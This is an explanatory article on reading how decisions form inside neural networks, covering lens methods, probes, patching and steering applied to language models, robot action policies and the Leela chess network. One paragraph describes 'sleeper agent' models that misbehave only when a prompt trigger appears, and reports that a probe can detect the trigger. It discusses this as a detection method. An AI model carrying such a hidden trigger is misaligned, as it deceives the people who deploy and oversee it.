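# Reading decisions as they form inside robot policies and game-playing agents

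## What is meant by reading a decision as it forms?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. Interpretability researchers study these calculations, and some of them track how a single output forms by decoding what the network has computed partway through and comparing it with the final output. They developed the technique on language models, whose output is the next word of a text. Since then they have tried it on networks whose output is an action, such as a chess move, a step in a puzzle game or a command to a robot's motors.

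A robot arm is positioned over a table, with a red mug on its left and a blue bowl on its right. Someone types "pick up the mug". A *policy*, the network that maps what an agent observes to what it does next, takes in the camera image and the sentence. It returns a few numbers that specify how far to move the gripper along each axis, how far to turn it, and whether to close it, and the arm swings left.

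The network's choice of the mug can reasonably be dated to three different events. The first is the arrival of the sentence, because in many networks nothing random happens after that. The second is the first layer at which an observer could have predicted "left" from the internal numbers alone. The third is the moment the fingers closed on the handle, because until then the arm could still have turned round. Studies that report "early" or "late" decisions have often measured different events.

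### A running sum

Most of the networks in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (fragments of words, or patches of an image) and gives each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each one computes a correction and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the correction that layer adds. The correction has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each vector on its own. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). Researchers call this running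 total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the total by one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and uses those to choose the next word.

Each layer only adds to a running total, so a partial total is in the same space as the final one. It is therefore at least reasonable to ask what a partial total would mean if we treated it as final.

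### Decoding the middle of a network

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does exactly this. It takes the vector at an intermediate layer, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, and looks at the resulting scores:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that the true output depends on $h_\ell$ plus all the corrections made by later layers, which the logit lens assumes are zero. This assumption does little harm in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the decoded predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one. It fails badly in other models, such as BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, where the top-ranked word in more than half the layers is often the input word rather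 than a plausible continuation.

The readout can be biased even where it looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the decoded probabilities of GPT-Neo-2.7B over many positions and compared them with the averages of its real output. At most layers the two differed by four to five bits on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. By comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The bias arises because the corrections made by later layers do not average out to zero and the directions that carry information change from layer to layer, so the final matrix decodes the earlier vectors inaccurately.

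Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, adds a small learned translation for each layer before the usual decoding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only the translator's matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, so that the decoded distribution matches the model's own final distribution as closely as possible. This sharply reduces the bias. Because the target is the model's output, whether or not it is correct, training does not reward the translator for adding information the model lacks.

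However, a translator that learns to predict the final answer will use whatever in the intermediate vector correlates with that answer, including material that the network turns into an answer only several layers later. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more aggressively than the logit lens does. The tuned lens can therefore show a decision too early, while the logit lens can miss one that exists in some other format. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned translation with a measurement of how strongly a small change in the vector at this layer would move the final vector at the same or later positions, averaged over many texts. It is meant to show what the vector disposes the model to say, now or later in the text, and works best in the middle layers.

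All these lenses decode activations into the model's own outputs, whereas a *probe* can decode them into other quantities. A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from the activations, such as which object the gripper is heading for or whether it is holding anything. If the probe succeeds on fresh data, the activations contain that information. The network may not use it, though, because activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful enough probe can also compute the quantity from other information in the activations. Researchers guard against this by training the same probe on random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones.

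For some jobs, it is enough that the information is present in the model. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agent" models, which misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Such a probe can serve as an alarm even if no one understands the mechanism behind the misbehavior.

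### Changing the middle of a network

To learn what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*, using a browser tool they built for non-experts. Without patching, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They took the vector at the word "Tower", twenty layers up, from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model's completion changed to "Paris". The logit lens, applied to that same vector, ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third, so the top-ranked word was a poor guide to the vector's effect.

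*Steering* works with a general direction instead of one donor run. In the table-top case, a researcher could average the internal vectors from many runs in which the arm went for the mug, subtract the average from runs in which it went for the bowl, and add the difference, scaled by some strength $\alpha$, while the arm is on its way to the bowl:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

If the arm changes course, the direction $v$ influences the choice. The mechanism is still unknown, because a strong push may act through several features at once or through a pathway the network never uses on its own. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one task or model may not work on another.

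### What comes out at the end

The lenses were made for a vocabulary of words. Policies produce several other kinds of output, and what one can hope to read depends on the kind.

Chess networks are the most similar to language models. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, assigns a probability to each legal move, so a readout at an intermediate layer can rank all the moves.

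Robot policies have to produce quantities. Many current ones are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are built on a vision-language model and turn images and an instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides the range of each quantity into 256 bins and assigns a token to each bin, so it can still produce its output as a language model does. It writes an action as seven tokens, one after another. The unembedding matrix still applies, but these tokens have an order that words lack. If the top choice shifts to a neighbouring bin between two layers, the arm's movement hardly changes, whereas a shift from the leftmost bin to the rightmost sends the arm to the other object.

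A successor, OpenVLA-OFT (2025), removes the bins and uses a small output network to produce the numbers directly, so there are no probabilities to inspect. If a readout from halfway through the network gives "straight ahead", that could reflect a settled plan to go straight, or an unsettled one in which left and right cancel out.

The company Physical Intelligence took a different approach in π0 (2024). A separate network, the *action expert*, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into an *action chunk*, here fifty future commands produced together. It uses flow matching, which moves the numbers along a learned velocity field. No single layer of π0 holds "the action" the way the last layer of a language model holds the next word. An *action lens* applies a policy's own action readout, whatever its form, to an intermediate layer.

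Such models control many kinds of robots. Physical Intelligence has used its models on one-armed and two-armed table-top robots and on wheeled robots that tidy rooms. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics has controlled two-armed table-top robots and the humanoid Apollo, and Figure built its Helix model for its own humanoids. Interpretability research covers a much narrower range, mostly single arms in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of table-top tasks.

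### Three clocks

"By what point had it decided?" presupposes a clock, and a robot policy has up to three of them.

*Depth* counts layers within one forward pass, which is one trip through the network from input to output. The pass takes a fraction of a second and ends before the arm receives any command. A claim that the policy had chosen the mug by layer 12 is a claim about depth. OpenVLA is more complicated because it makes a separate forward pass for each of its seven tokens, and the sideways movement may settle at a different layer from the grip.

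*Denoising steps* exist only in policies that generate actions from noise. In π0, the vision-language part processes the image and the sentence once, and the action expert then runs through all its layers at each of the ten steps that produce a chunk of actions. A choice might be fixed in the early layers within each step and still change between steps, or the image and the sentence might fix it before the first step begins.

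*Time in the world* is ordinary clock time. The policy takes an observation, produces a chunk of commands, waits while the robot carries out some of them, and then takes another observation. At fifty commands a second, a full chunk from π0 covers one second of movement, and nothing that happens on the table can change it until the next observation. The policy therefore chooses the later commands in a chunk before the situation they are meant for has arisen. But each new observation can reverse the previous choice. The policy may have "decided" on the mug at every layer and denoising step of one chunk and still send the arm toward the bowl in the next.

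Models that reason in writing before they answer have something similar to this last clock. The model runs a full forward pass to write each word, and that word becomes part of the input to the next pass, so an answer can form, change and settle over hundreds of passes.

### Three senses of "decided"

Even with the clock fixed, the word "decided" can mean at least three things.

A choice is *readable* when an observer using a stated decoder can predict it from the network's internal state. Readability depends on the decoder as much as on the network. The observer must also predict the choice better than someone who sees only the input, because if a mug is the only object on the table, anyone can predict that the robot will choose it without access to the network.

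A choice is *determined* when the computation up to that point fixes it. Taken literally, this definition makes every output determined before the first layer runs, because the weights, the picture, the sentence and any random numbers fix the whole calculation. It is more useful to ask whether a particular vector at a particular layer carries enough information to settle the outcome, or whether later layers still bring in something decisive from elsewhere. Patching can test this. If the vector from a mug run, placed in a bowl run, sends the arm to the mug, it carried enough, at least in that setting.

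A choice is *irreversible* when intervening no longer changes it. Inside the network, this depends on the intervention, because someone with unlimited access can always change the choice by overwriting the final layer. A claim of irreversibility is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the kind of intervention, where it is applied and how large it is. Irreversibility is simpler outside the network, where a stop button no longer helps once the gripper has released a mug over a hard floor.

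These senses differ in practice. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open language models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer and layer, he averaged the models' internal states over the questions that received that answer, then checked how often a new question's state was closest to the average for its own answer. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. All four models showed such a jump within one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through their layers.

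The answer was readable from about the middle layers, but it could still be changed later. Rana took questions that the models had answered wrongly and shifted the state from the wrong answer's average to the right answer's average. At 90% of the depth, long after the jump, this produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Rana concedes that a shift that late is large and may simply write in the new answer, but the result still shows that a readable answer can remain open to change almost until the last layer.

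An intervention can fail because the choice is already firm or because the choice has not yet reached the place where the intervention is made. In the layers below the jump, Rana found that the same kind of shift almost never worked, correcting at most 1% of wrong answers. He suggests, though he did not test this, that the answer arrives at the last word of the question only at the jump and overwrites anything put there earlier. If so, someone who defined a decision as the point where interventions stop working would wrongly conclude that the models had decided in the earliest layers.

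*Commitment* below means the point after which the eventual action no longer changes, as determined by a readout or intervention specified in each case.

### What language models have shown

Much of the recent work on text models reports that answers settle well before the model finishes its computation. The clearest example comes from multiple-choice questions. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four models of two to eight billion parameters and tracked how each layer ranked the answer letters. In each model, the eventual answer rose most in rank at a single layer. This layer was 56% of the way up in Llama and 80% in Granite, and its position hardly changed across four sets of questions. Accuracy was near chance in the layers below it. For Qwen on everyday-reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 26% before that layer to 87% at it, and the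 remaining eleven layers brought no further improvement.

"Hard decision" is a strong name for this. The definition picks the layer with the largest improvement, and every network has one, so the evidence for a decision is the size of that improvement. The improvement is more modest for Llama, whose accuracy rose by a further 14 to 17 points after the supposed decision on three of the four question sets. The readout also tracks only the letters A to D. A model could hold the right answer in some other form for many layers before attaching it to a letter, and the logit lens would not show it. The effect was weaker when the models wrote out solutions to arithmetic problems.

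Other measurements put the decisive change later. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens and found that answer probabilities were near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers, and often climbed steeply near the final layer. Removing the answer's direction from the internal state changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for one 32-billion-parameter model on a logic task, with the strongest effect in late layers.

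Some of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, used the tuned lens on ten models to follow how surprising each word of a text appeared at every layer. They computed the average depth of the change, weighting each layer by how much the surprise changed there. For the typical word, this was between 38% and 50% of the way up the network, depending on the model. When they instead used the same data to find the layer by which 90% of the change was complete, it was in the top fifth of the network for most words.

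Riccio and Maturo also cite a finding that the top-ranked word in a language model tends to settle first, then the second-ranked, and so on, and that untrained networks with random weights show the same order. A curve with this order therefore does not by itself show an orderly process of deciding, and a robot study that reports such a sequence needs an untrained network for comparison.

The same pattern appears over the longer span of written reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut models' reasoning short after each sentence and forced an answer. In most cases, one sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. Gemma typically reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They call the text after it "epiphenomenal", a by-product without influence on the answer, but their own stress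 test on gpt-oss-20b shows only that it has less influence than the earlier text. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after that sentence, 95% of answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they did so before it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%, so errors in the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

A probe can recover information from a model before the model has settled on an answer, so a successful probe does not show that a decision has been made. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested this on calculations that models write out. Linear probes could recover the carries, the intermediate results passed from one step to the next, at the prompt, during the working and at the answer. But the answer the model would have given if made to reply immediately changed a good deal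 along the way, and usually became stably correct only near the end. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) accordingly dates commitment to the point when the model's own preference among a fixed set of answers stops changing. This is harder to check at every stage in a robot, because few policies can be stopped partway through their layers and made to act on what they have computed so far.

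## How can a layer-wise readout be made to work on robot actions?

The logit lens is easy to apply to language models because of properties those models share. Goyal's 2026 workshop paper, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists seven such properties and draws a caution from each for applying interpretability tools to VLAs. The properties include a single residual stream, a single unembedding matrix, layers that are all built alike, one forward pass per output, and a checkable target token. Goyal sorts VLAs into seven architecture types and argues that a VLA lacks between two and six of these properties, depending on its type. The tools still return plausible numbers on such a model, but those numbers can't be interpreted as they would be for a language model.

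### Where the language-model assumptions fail

Two widely studied policies, π0.5 (the successor to π0) and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, show what this looks like in practice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how each is built.

π0.5 has two residual streams. A vision-language model of about three billion parameters runs alongside an action expert of 300 million, and at each layer the action expert attends to the vision-language model's vectors as well as its own. "What does layer 10 contain?" therefore has two answers. In GR00T, the vision-language model encodes the scene and the instruction, and a separate action module then draws on the resulting vectors.

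A vector's position matters as well as its layer. Every position in a language model holds a piece of text, while a VLA mixes image patches, words, and readings from the robot's joints, and its action module adds positions for the future commands. Wulff and Cangelosi cite evidence that averaging activations over positions destroys information the action depends on, even when the averaged version scores well on standard reconstruction measures.

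π0.5 and GR00T both turn the last layer's vectors into numbers through an output stage instead of an unembedding matrix. The scaling in that stage depends on the denoising step, so the same vector can decode to different numbers at different steps. π0.5 runs its 18 layers ten times, which gives 180 places to read, and GR00T runs its 32 layers four times, which gives 128.

GR00T's layers also differ from one another, alternating between cross-attention to the vision-language model's output and self-attention. By default, the words of the instruction are accessible only at every fourth layer, so a jump in the readout at one of those layers may simply reflect when the words become available. Wulff and Cangelosi found that changes to the instruction affected GR00T in a periodic pattern that matched these layers. They treat the architecture as only a likely explanation, because the two models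 differ in other ways too.

The missing target token is harder to replace. When a language model completes a sentence about the Colosseum, a researcher can check how highly each layer ranks "Rome". But a robot can pick up a mug in many ways, so there is no single correct set of numbers to look for at each layer.

Activation patching needs a fresh run for every layer and position. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all those results at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Wulff and Cangelosi ran both methods on both policies. The estimates closely followed the real patching results in GR00T but not in π0.5, and no one could have detected this difference from the estimates alone.

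### Reading a policy's weights as words

Some VLAs still write their actions as tokens, so their unembedding matrix is intact. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took advantage of this in OpenVLA and in a version of π0 that produces action tokens. They decoded the fixed weights of each layer's MLP, also called a feedforward network, instead of the residual stream. The output of such a network is a weighted sum:

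$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$, called value vectors, are the same for every input. The input $x$ determines only the strengths $f_i(x)$ with which the network adds them to the residual stream. Because value vectors are added there, the unembedding matrix can score every token in the vocabulary against each one, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as its label. For one value vector in layer 15 of the π0 model, "tough", "strength" and "strongest" scored highly. For another, in layer 18, Spanish given names did.

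To see how much of this organisation survives robot training, Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of the π0 model and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 is built on. They checked whether at least four of each vector's top thirty tokens shared a pattern. Such patterns were about equally common in both models, although π0 had learned to output only actions. Robot training had converted fewer than a quarter of the neurons to action prediction. Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top tokens in every layer, with the largest share in the last layer.

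Häon and colleagues conclude from this that VLAs reason about their actions from the earliest layers onwards, which is more than the count can support. The weights don't change with the camera input, so they show what a layer can add, not what it does add while the robot is choosing between a mug and a bowl. The labels also come from the unchanged unembedding matrix, which is unreliable on the early layers of several language models, so a vector labelled with Spanish names may have a quite different function in a robot policy.

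Their next experiment tested whether the labels predict behaviour. They chose a group of value vectors with related labels, clamped each strength $f_i(x)$ to a constant $\alpha$, and let the policy run. They tested OpenVLA this way in simulation on ten long tasks from LIBERO, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. Clamping "fast" vectors produced movements 28% larger on average than clamping "slow" ones. The 28% compares "fast" with "slow", so it does not show how far either departs from normal behaviour. The size of the effect ranged from negligible to large, depending on the number of vectors and the value of $\alpha$.

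Häon and colleagues also compared "up" vectors from different layers. Vectors from all layers moved the gripper by an average of 0.098 in the simulator's units, compared with 0.086 for those from only the later half and 0.007 for those from only the earlier half. Motion concepts may sit mostly in the later layers. But the researchers used the unembedding matrix to choose the vectors, and if it mislabels early ones, many of the early "up" vectors may have had nothing to do with "up".

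The physical test used a UR5, an industrial arm that the π0 model had not been trained on. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, lifting it to a low, medium or high level. They fine-tuned a separate version on 120 recordings of the arm putting a toy seal on a plate at three different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then clamped six value vectors at a time, which they had picked by searching the labels for words such as "low" or "slow".

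Clamping the "low" vectors gave the lowest lifts over ten runs, and clamping the "slow" vectors gave the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect compared with no intervention, perhaps because the model's usual behaviour was already high and fast. Six random vectors also had little effect, which suggests that the labels carry useful information. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction worked less well than clamping.

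The speed result is weaker than it sounds. At each moment, the researchers computed the commands for every condition but executed only the unsteered ones. The "slow" vectors therefore produced smaller commands but never slowed the arm. In the height test, the arm did carry out the steered commands.

A vector's label is also only a rough guide to the direction of its effect. One of the six "low" vectors had "low", "high", "low", "high" as its top four tokens (the repeats are spelling variants), so it seems to relate to height in general. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same vector can behave differently in another model or task.

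### Applying the policy's own action readout

The action expert in a policy that generates continuous commands from noise has no vocabulary, so decoding into words does not work. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore built an action lens from the output stage each policy already has. They applied it to π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions.

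For each policy, they recorded one successful rollout on a LIBERO task in which the robot puts a named object in a basket. At each point where the policy had generated a new action chunk, they reran the generation with the original instruction and three altered ones. The first named a different object in the scene, the second named something absent from it, and the third was a random sentence. The robot did not execute the new actions, and the camera images, robot state and starting noise stayed the same, so any difference between the reruns came from the instruction.

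At layer $\ell$ of denoising step $s$, the lens takes the hidden vectors $h$ at the action positions and passes them through the policy's output stage $R_s$. The result is a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the partly denoised action should change. The lens then applies that velocity for a single denoising step:

$$\hat{A}_q^{(s,\ell)} = X_q^{(s)} + \Delta_s\, R_s\!\left(h_q^{(s,\ell)}\right)$$

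Here $q$ is the instruction, $X_q^{(s)}$ is the noisy action before the step, and $\Delta_s$ is the step size. The deviation is the mean squared difference from the original instruction's readout at the same layer and step:

$$D_q^{(s,\ell)} = \frac{1}{HC}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\hat{A}_{q,i,c}^{(s,\ell)} - \hat{A}_{\text{orig},i,c}^{(s,\ell)}\right)^2$$

$H$ is the number of future commands and $C$ is the number of coordinates in each, which is seven in LIBERO: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Jiang and colleagues average the deviation over all the action chunks in the rollout. The readout itself differs between policies:

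| Policy | Denoising steps × layers | Commands × coordinates | Output stage used as the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 × 18 | 10 × 7 | Step-dependent normalisation, then the output projection |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4 × 32 | 16 × 7 | Output normalisation with step-dependent scaling, the output projection, then a mapping for the LIBERO robot |
| FastWAM | 10 × 30 | 32 × 7 | The trained action head that the policy normally uses |
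| LingBot-VA | 10 × 30 | 16 × 7 (12 × 7 in the first chunk) | Step-dependent normalisation, then the output projection |

In all four policies, absent nouns generally caused the smallest deviations, other objects in the scene caused larger ones, and random sentences caused the largest. The gaps mostly widened towards the later denoising steps. It is encouraging that four different designs show the same order, but each policy was tested on only one rollout. Random sentences may also have a large effect because they are strange, since Jiang and colleagues filled their templates from word lists without checking that the results made sense.

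The widening of the gaps partly follows from the formula. The difference between two readouts has two parts:

$$\hat{A}_q - \hat{A}_{\text{orig}} = \left(X_q - X_{\text{orig}}\right) + \Delta_s\left(R_s(h_q) - R_s(h_{\text{orig}})\right)$$

The first bracket contains the differences produced by earlier denoising steps, and it is the same at every layer. It is zero at the first step because the runs start from identical noise. By the last step it can be large, so even a layer whose two velocities agree exactly will show a deviation. A particular layer's contribution appears only in the second bracket.

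The step size also affects the scale. With ten equal steps, $\Delta_s$ is one tenth, so the squared velocity difference at the first step is multiplied by a hundredth, compared with a sixteenth for four equal steps. The heights of different policies' curves therefore cannot be compared directly. The lens also does not estimate the finished action, which would require following the velocity through all the remaining denoising time.

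Jiang and colleagues give a more basic warning that a deviation does not measure movement towards the instructed object. If the original instruction names the ketchup and the altered one names the milk, a deviation could mean that the arm is turning towards the milk, slowing down, or drifting away from both. Their separate rollouts support this warning, because the policies mostly went for the original object even though probes could recover the new one from the activations.

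To measure direction, a researcher would need an action $a_{\text{milk}}$ from a run that really does go to the milk from the same starting state, and an action $a_{\text{ketchup}}$ for the original target. The change in the readout could then be projected onto the line between them:

$$p = \frac{\left(\hat{A}_q - \hat{A}_{\text{orig}}\right)\cdot\left(a_{\text{milk}} - a_{\text{ketchup}}\right)}{\left\|a_{\text{milk}} - a_{\text{ketchup}}\right\|^2}$$

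A value of 0 would mean no movement from the ketchup action towards the milk action, and 1 would mean a shift as large as the difference between them. The measure would work best on estimates of the finished action, because a single early denoising step changes very little.

### When the readout is zero

Direction is not the only thing a single number can hide. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and its target, and the human demonstrators passed it on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half. A policy that learns to minimise squared error and cannot tell which route a demonstrator took faces this average loss for an output $a$:

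$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, which sends the arm into the vase. With absolute error, another common choice, every value from −1 to +1 gives the same loss of 1, so training does not favour either safe route over the collision.

Flow matching can avoid this problem because different starting noise can lead to different routes, but its early steps still involve averaging. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, π0.5 and GR00T learn their velocities by minimising squared error against the demonstrated action minus the starting noise. At the first step, the noisy action is pure noise and contains no information about the demonstrator's route, so the best prediction is the average action minus the noise. This prediction implies a finished action of 0, even in a policy that always ends at −1 or +1.

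A readout of 0 at an intermediate layer can therefore mean at least three things. The layer may contain no information about the route, so the readout returns its default value. The layer may represent both routes equally strongly. Or there may be no vase in the way, and the policy is about to go straight ahead.

OpenVLA's bins make these cases easy to separate, because they give a probability for each value. Two measures are needed. The standard deviation shows how widely the probability is spread along the axis, and the entropy shows how many bits it takes to specify which bin comes out. For 256 bins between −1 and +1, the clearest versions of the three cases look like this:

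| What the layer indicates | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all bins equally likely) | 0 | 0.58 | 8 bits |
| Left or right, equally likely | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Entropy alone would not be enough, because a readout split between two neighbouring bins near the centre also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its standard deviation is almost zero and the arm goes straight.

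Where the policy provides no probabilities, a researcher can train a classifier to supply them. Feng, Sun and Li (2026), in *PAIR*, sorted demonstrated action chunks into eight clusters of similar movements and trained a classifier to identify the cluster from each layer's activations. Such a classifier can give "left" and "right" separate scores, where a regression would return their average. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the confidence of a probe that predicts movement direction in π0.5 as a measure of certainty. However, if the demonstrators only ever went left or right, and did so equally often, a fifty-fifty score could mean either that the layer represents both options equally or that it contains no information about the direction.

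Experiments on the policy can settle some of these cases. In a flow-matching policy, a researcher can keep the image and the instruction fixed and generate the action many times from different noise. If the results cluster at −1 and +1, both routes were open. If they all lie near 0, the policy is going straight. To test a particular layer, the researcher can add a small push to the right at that layer and let the computation finish. An arm that was about to go straight should shift slightly, whereas one balanced between two routes may move all the way to +1. No change would be ambiguous, because later layers may overwrite the push with information from elsewhere.

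### An unchanged or a trained readout?

The action lens applies the policy's output stage unchanged. The alternative is to fit a translation for each layer, as the tuned lens does, with the policy's final action as the target. (Some policies instead have early-exit heads, which are output networks attached to intermediate layers.) If the translation is trained with squared error, the averaging problem returns. When a layer's vectors don't indicate whether the arm will go left or right, predicting the average of the two minimizes the error, so a trained readout of 0 may mean only that the direction can't be predicted from that layer. A 0 from the unchanged output stage is harder to interpret, because that stage was not fitted to the layer's vectors.

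Experiments on language models give good evidence that a trained readout can pick up information the model uses. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens and removed them from the model. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. Training the lens took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Robot datasets are much smaller, which was one reason Häon and colleagues chose a method that needs no additional training data.

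Feng and colleagues used only 500 camera frames to fit linear readouts to VLA-Adapter, a small VLA whose transformer has 24 layers. They fitted readouts before the first layer and after every layer. The readout after the first layer identified with 97% accuracy which of ten tasks the robot was doing, but this is no sign of an early decision because the instruction is part of the input. Accuracy for the cluster of movements rose more gradually, reaching 89% at the last layer. A readout of the exact commands explained 84% of their variation at the last layer and less at earlier layers.

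Those readouts learned to predict the demonstrator's actions, whereas a tuned lens learns to predict the model's own output. When the policy is about to make a mistake, a probe trained on demonstrations may predict a reach for the mug while the arm heads for the bowl, and still count as accurate because the demonstrator reached for the mug. Researchers who want to know what the robot will do next should train the readout on the policy's own actions, including its failures.

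Readability also depends on how the policy was trained. *PAIR* added a module that feeds information about likely actions into the action positions before the first layer. A linear readout of that module's output explained 88% of the variation in the commands, more than the original policy reached at its last layer. Although the action became readable 24 layers earlier, success on the LIBERO benchmark rose only from 97.3% to 98.4%.

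The main risk of a trained readout is that it can hide disagreement between layers. Suppose layer 10 of a policy always holds the opposite of the final sideways movement, and layer 11 always reverses it. When the arm is going to move right (+1), the unchanged output stage shows −1 at layer 10 and +1 at layer 11. A trained readout learns to flip the sign at layer 10, so it shows +1 at both layers. It predicts the final movement perfectly but hides the reversal.

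Language models do contain weaker versions of such reversals. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that in some models, neighbouring layers in the first two-thirds of the network tended to add opposing vectors to the residual stream. Other models showed no consistent pattern, so a researcher has to check each policy separately.

A trained readout can also be a worse guide to where an intervention will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose a layer for steering the language model Gemma-2-2B, then compared the choices with the best layer from an exhaustive search. The logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of five families of concepts, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. The tuned lens did worse even though it found much more geographical information in the middle layers. The paper's explanation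 is that steering acts through the model's real output matrix, which the logit lens also uses.

A translator that works at word positions may also be unsuitable for images, which make up much of a robot policy's input. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens at the positions where language models process parts of a picture. Across four pairings of a language model with an image encoder, the lens made slightly more of these positions interpretable in one pairing and fewer in the other three. In one pairing, the share of interpretable positions fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in the late layers.

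Running both kinds of readout on the same rollouts therefore makes sense. If the trained readout gives "right" at layer 10 and the unchanged one gives "left", the layer may hold the answer in another format, or a later layer may be reversing it. Patching can help distinguish these cases. A researcher can copy the layer-10 vector into a run that was heading left, then follow the unchanged readout layer by layer to see where the arm's direction changes.

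## What happens to a chess move between the first layer and the last?

Chess avoids most of the difficulties continuous robot commands cause. A player usually has thirty to forty legal moves, and a network that scores each one separately can't average a capture on the left and a capture on the right into a useless move between them. A chess engine can check whether the move a readout ranks first is good, and a researcher can let the readout play whole games to measure its strength. Lenses should therefore work on a chess network if they work on any network that acts.

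### Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero pairs a neural network with a search program that explores possible moves and replies. Most of the experiments below examine the network without the search, in a version with 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) and about 100 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and represents it with 768 numbers. Every square can attend to every other.

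After the last layer, the policy head converts each square's vector into two new ones, $s$ for the square as the start of a move and $t$ for the square as its destination. Apart from some extra steps for pawn promotions, the score of a move from square $i$ to square $j$ is

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = s_i \cdot t_j$$

The head discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. A second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

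The network learned from games that earlier Leela networks played against themselves using search. The search visits promising moves more often, and the policy head learned to predict each move's share of the visits. The network therefore has to approximate in a single pass what the search found by examining hundreds of positions.

### Does the network look ahead?

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network only recognises familiar patterns or also works out where a move leads. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6 with check, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a white rook mates on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

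They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller Leela network does not. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered the larger network's output but hardly affected the smaller one's. They then ran the larger network on the original board, replacing one square's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered board's run.

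They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square in each position lowered them by only 0.55 on average. The choice of the first move therefore depends on information held at a square where a piece will land two moves later.

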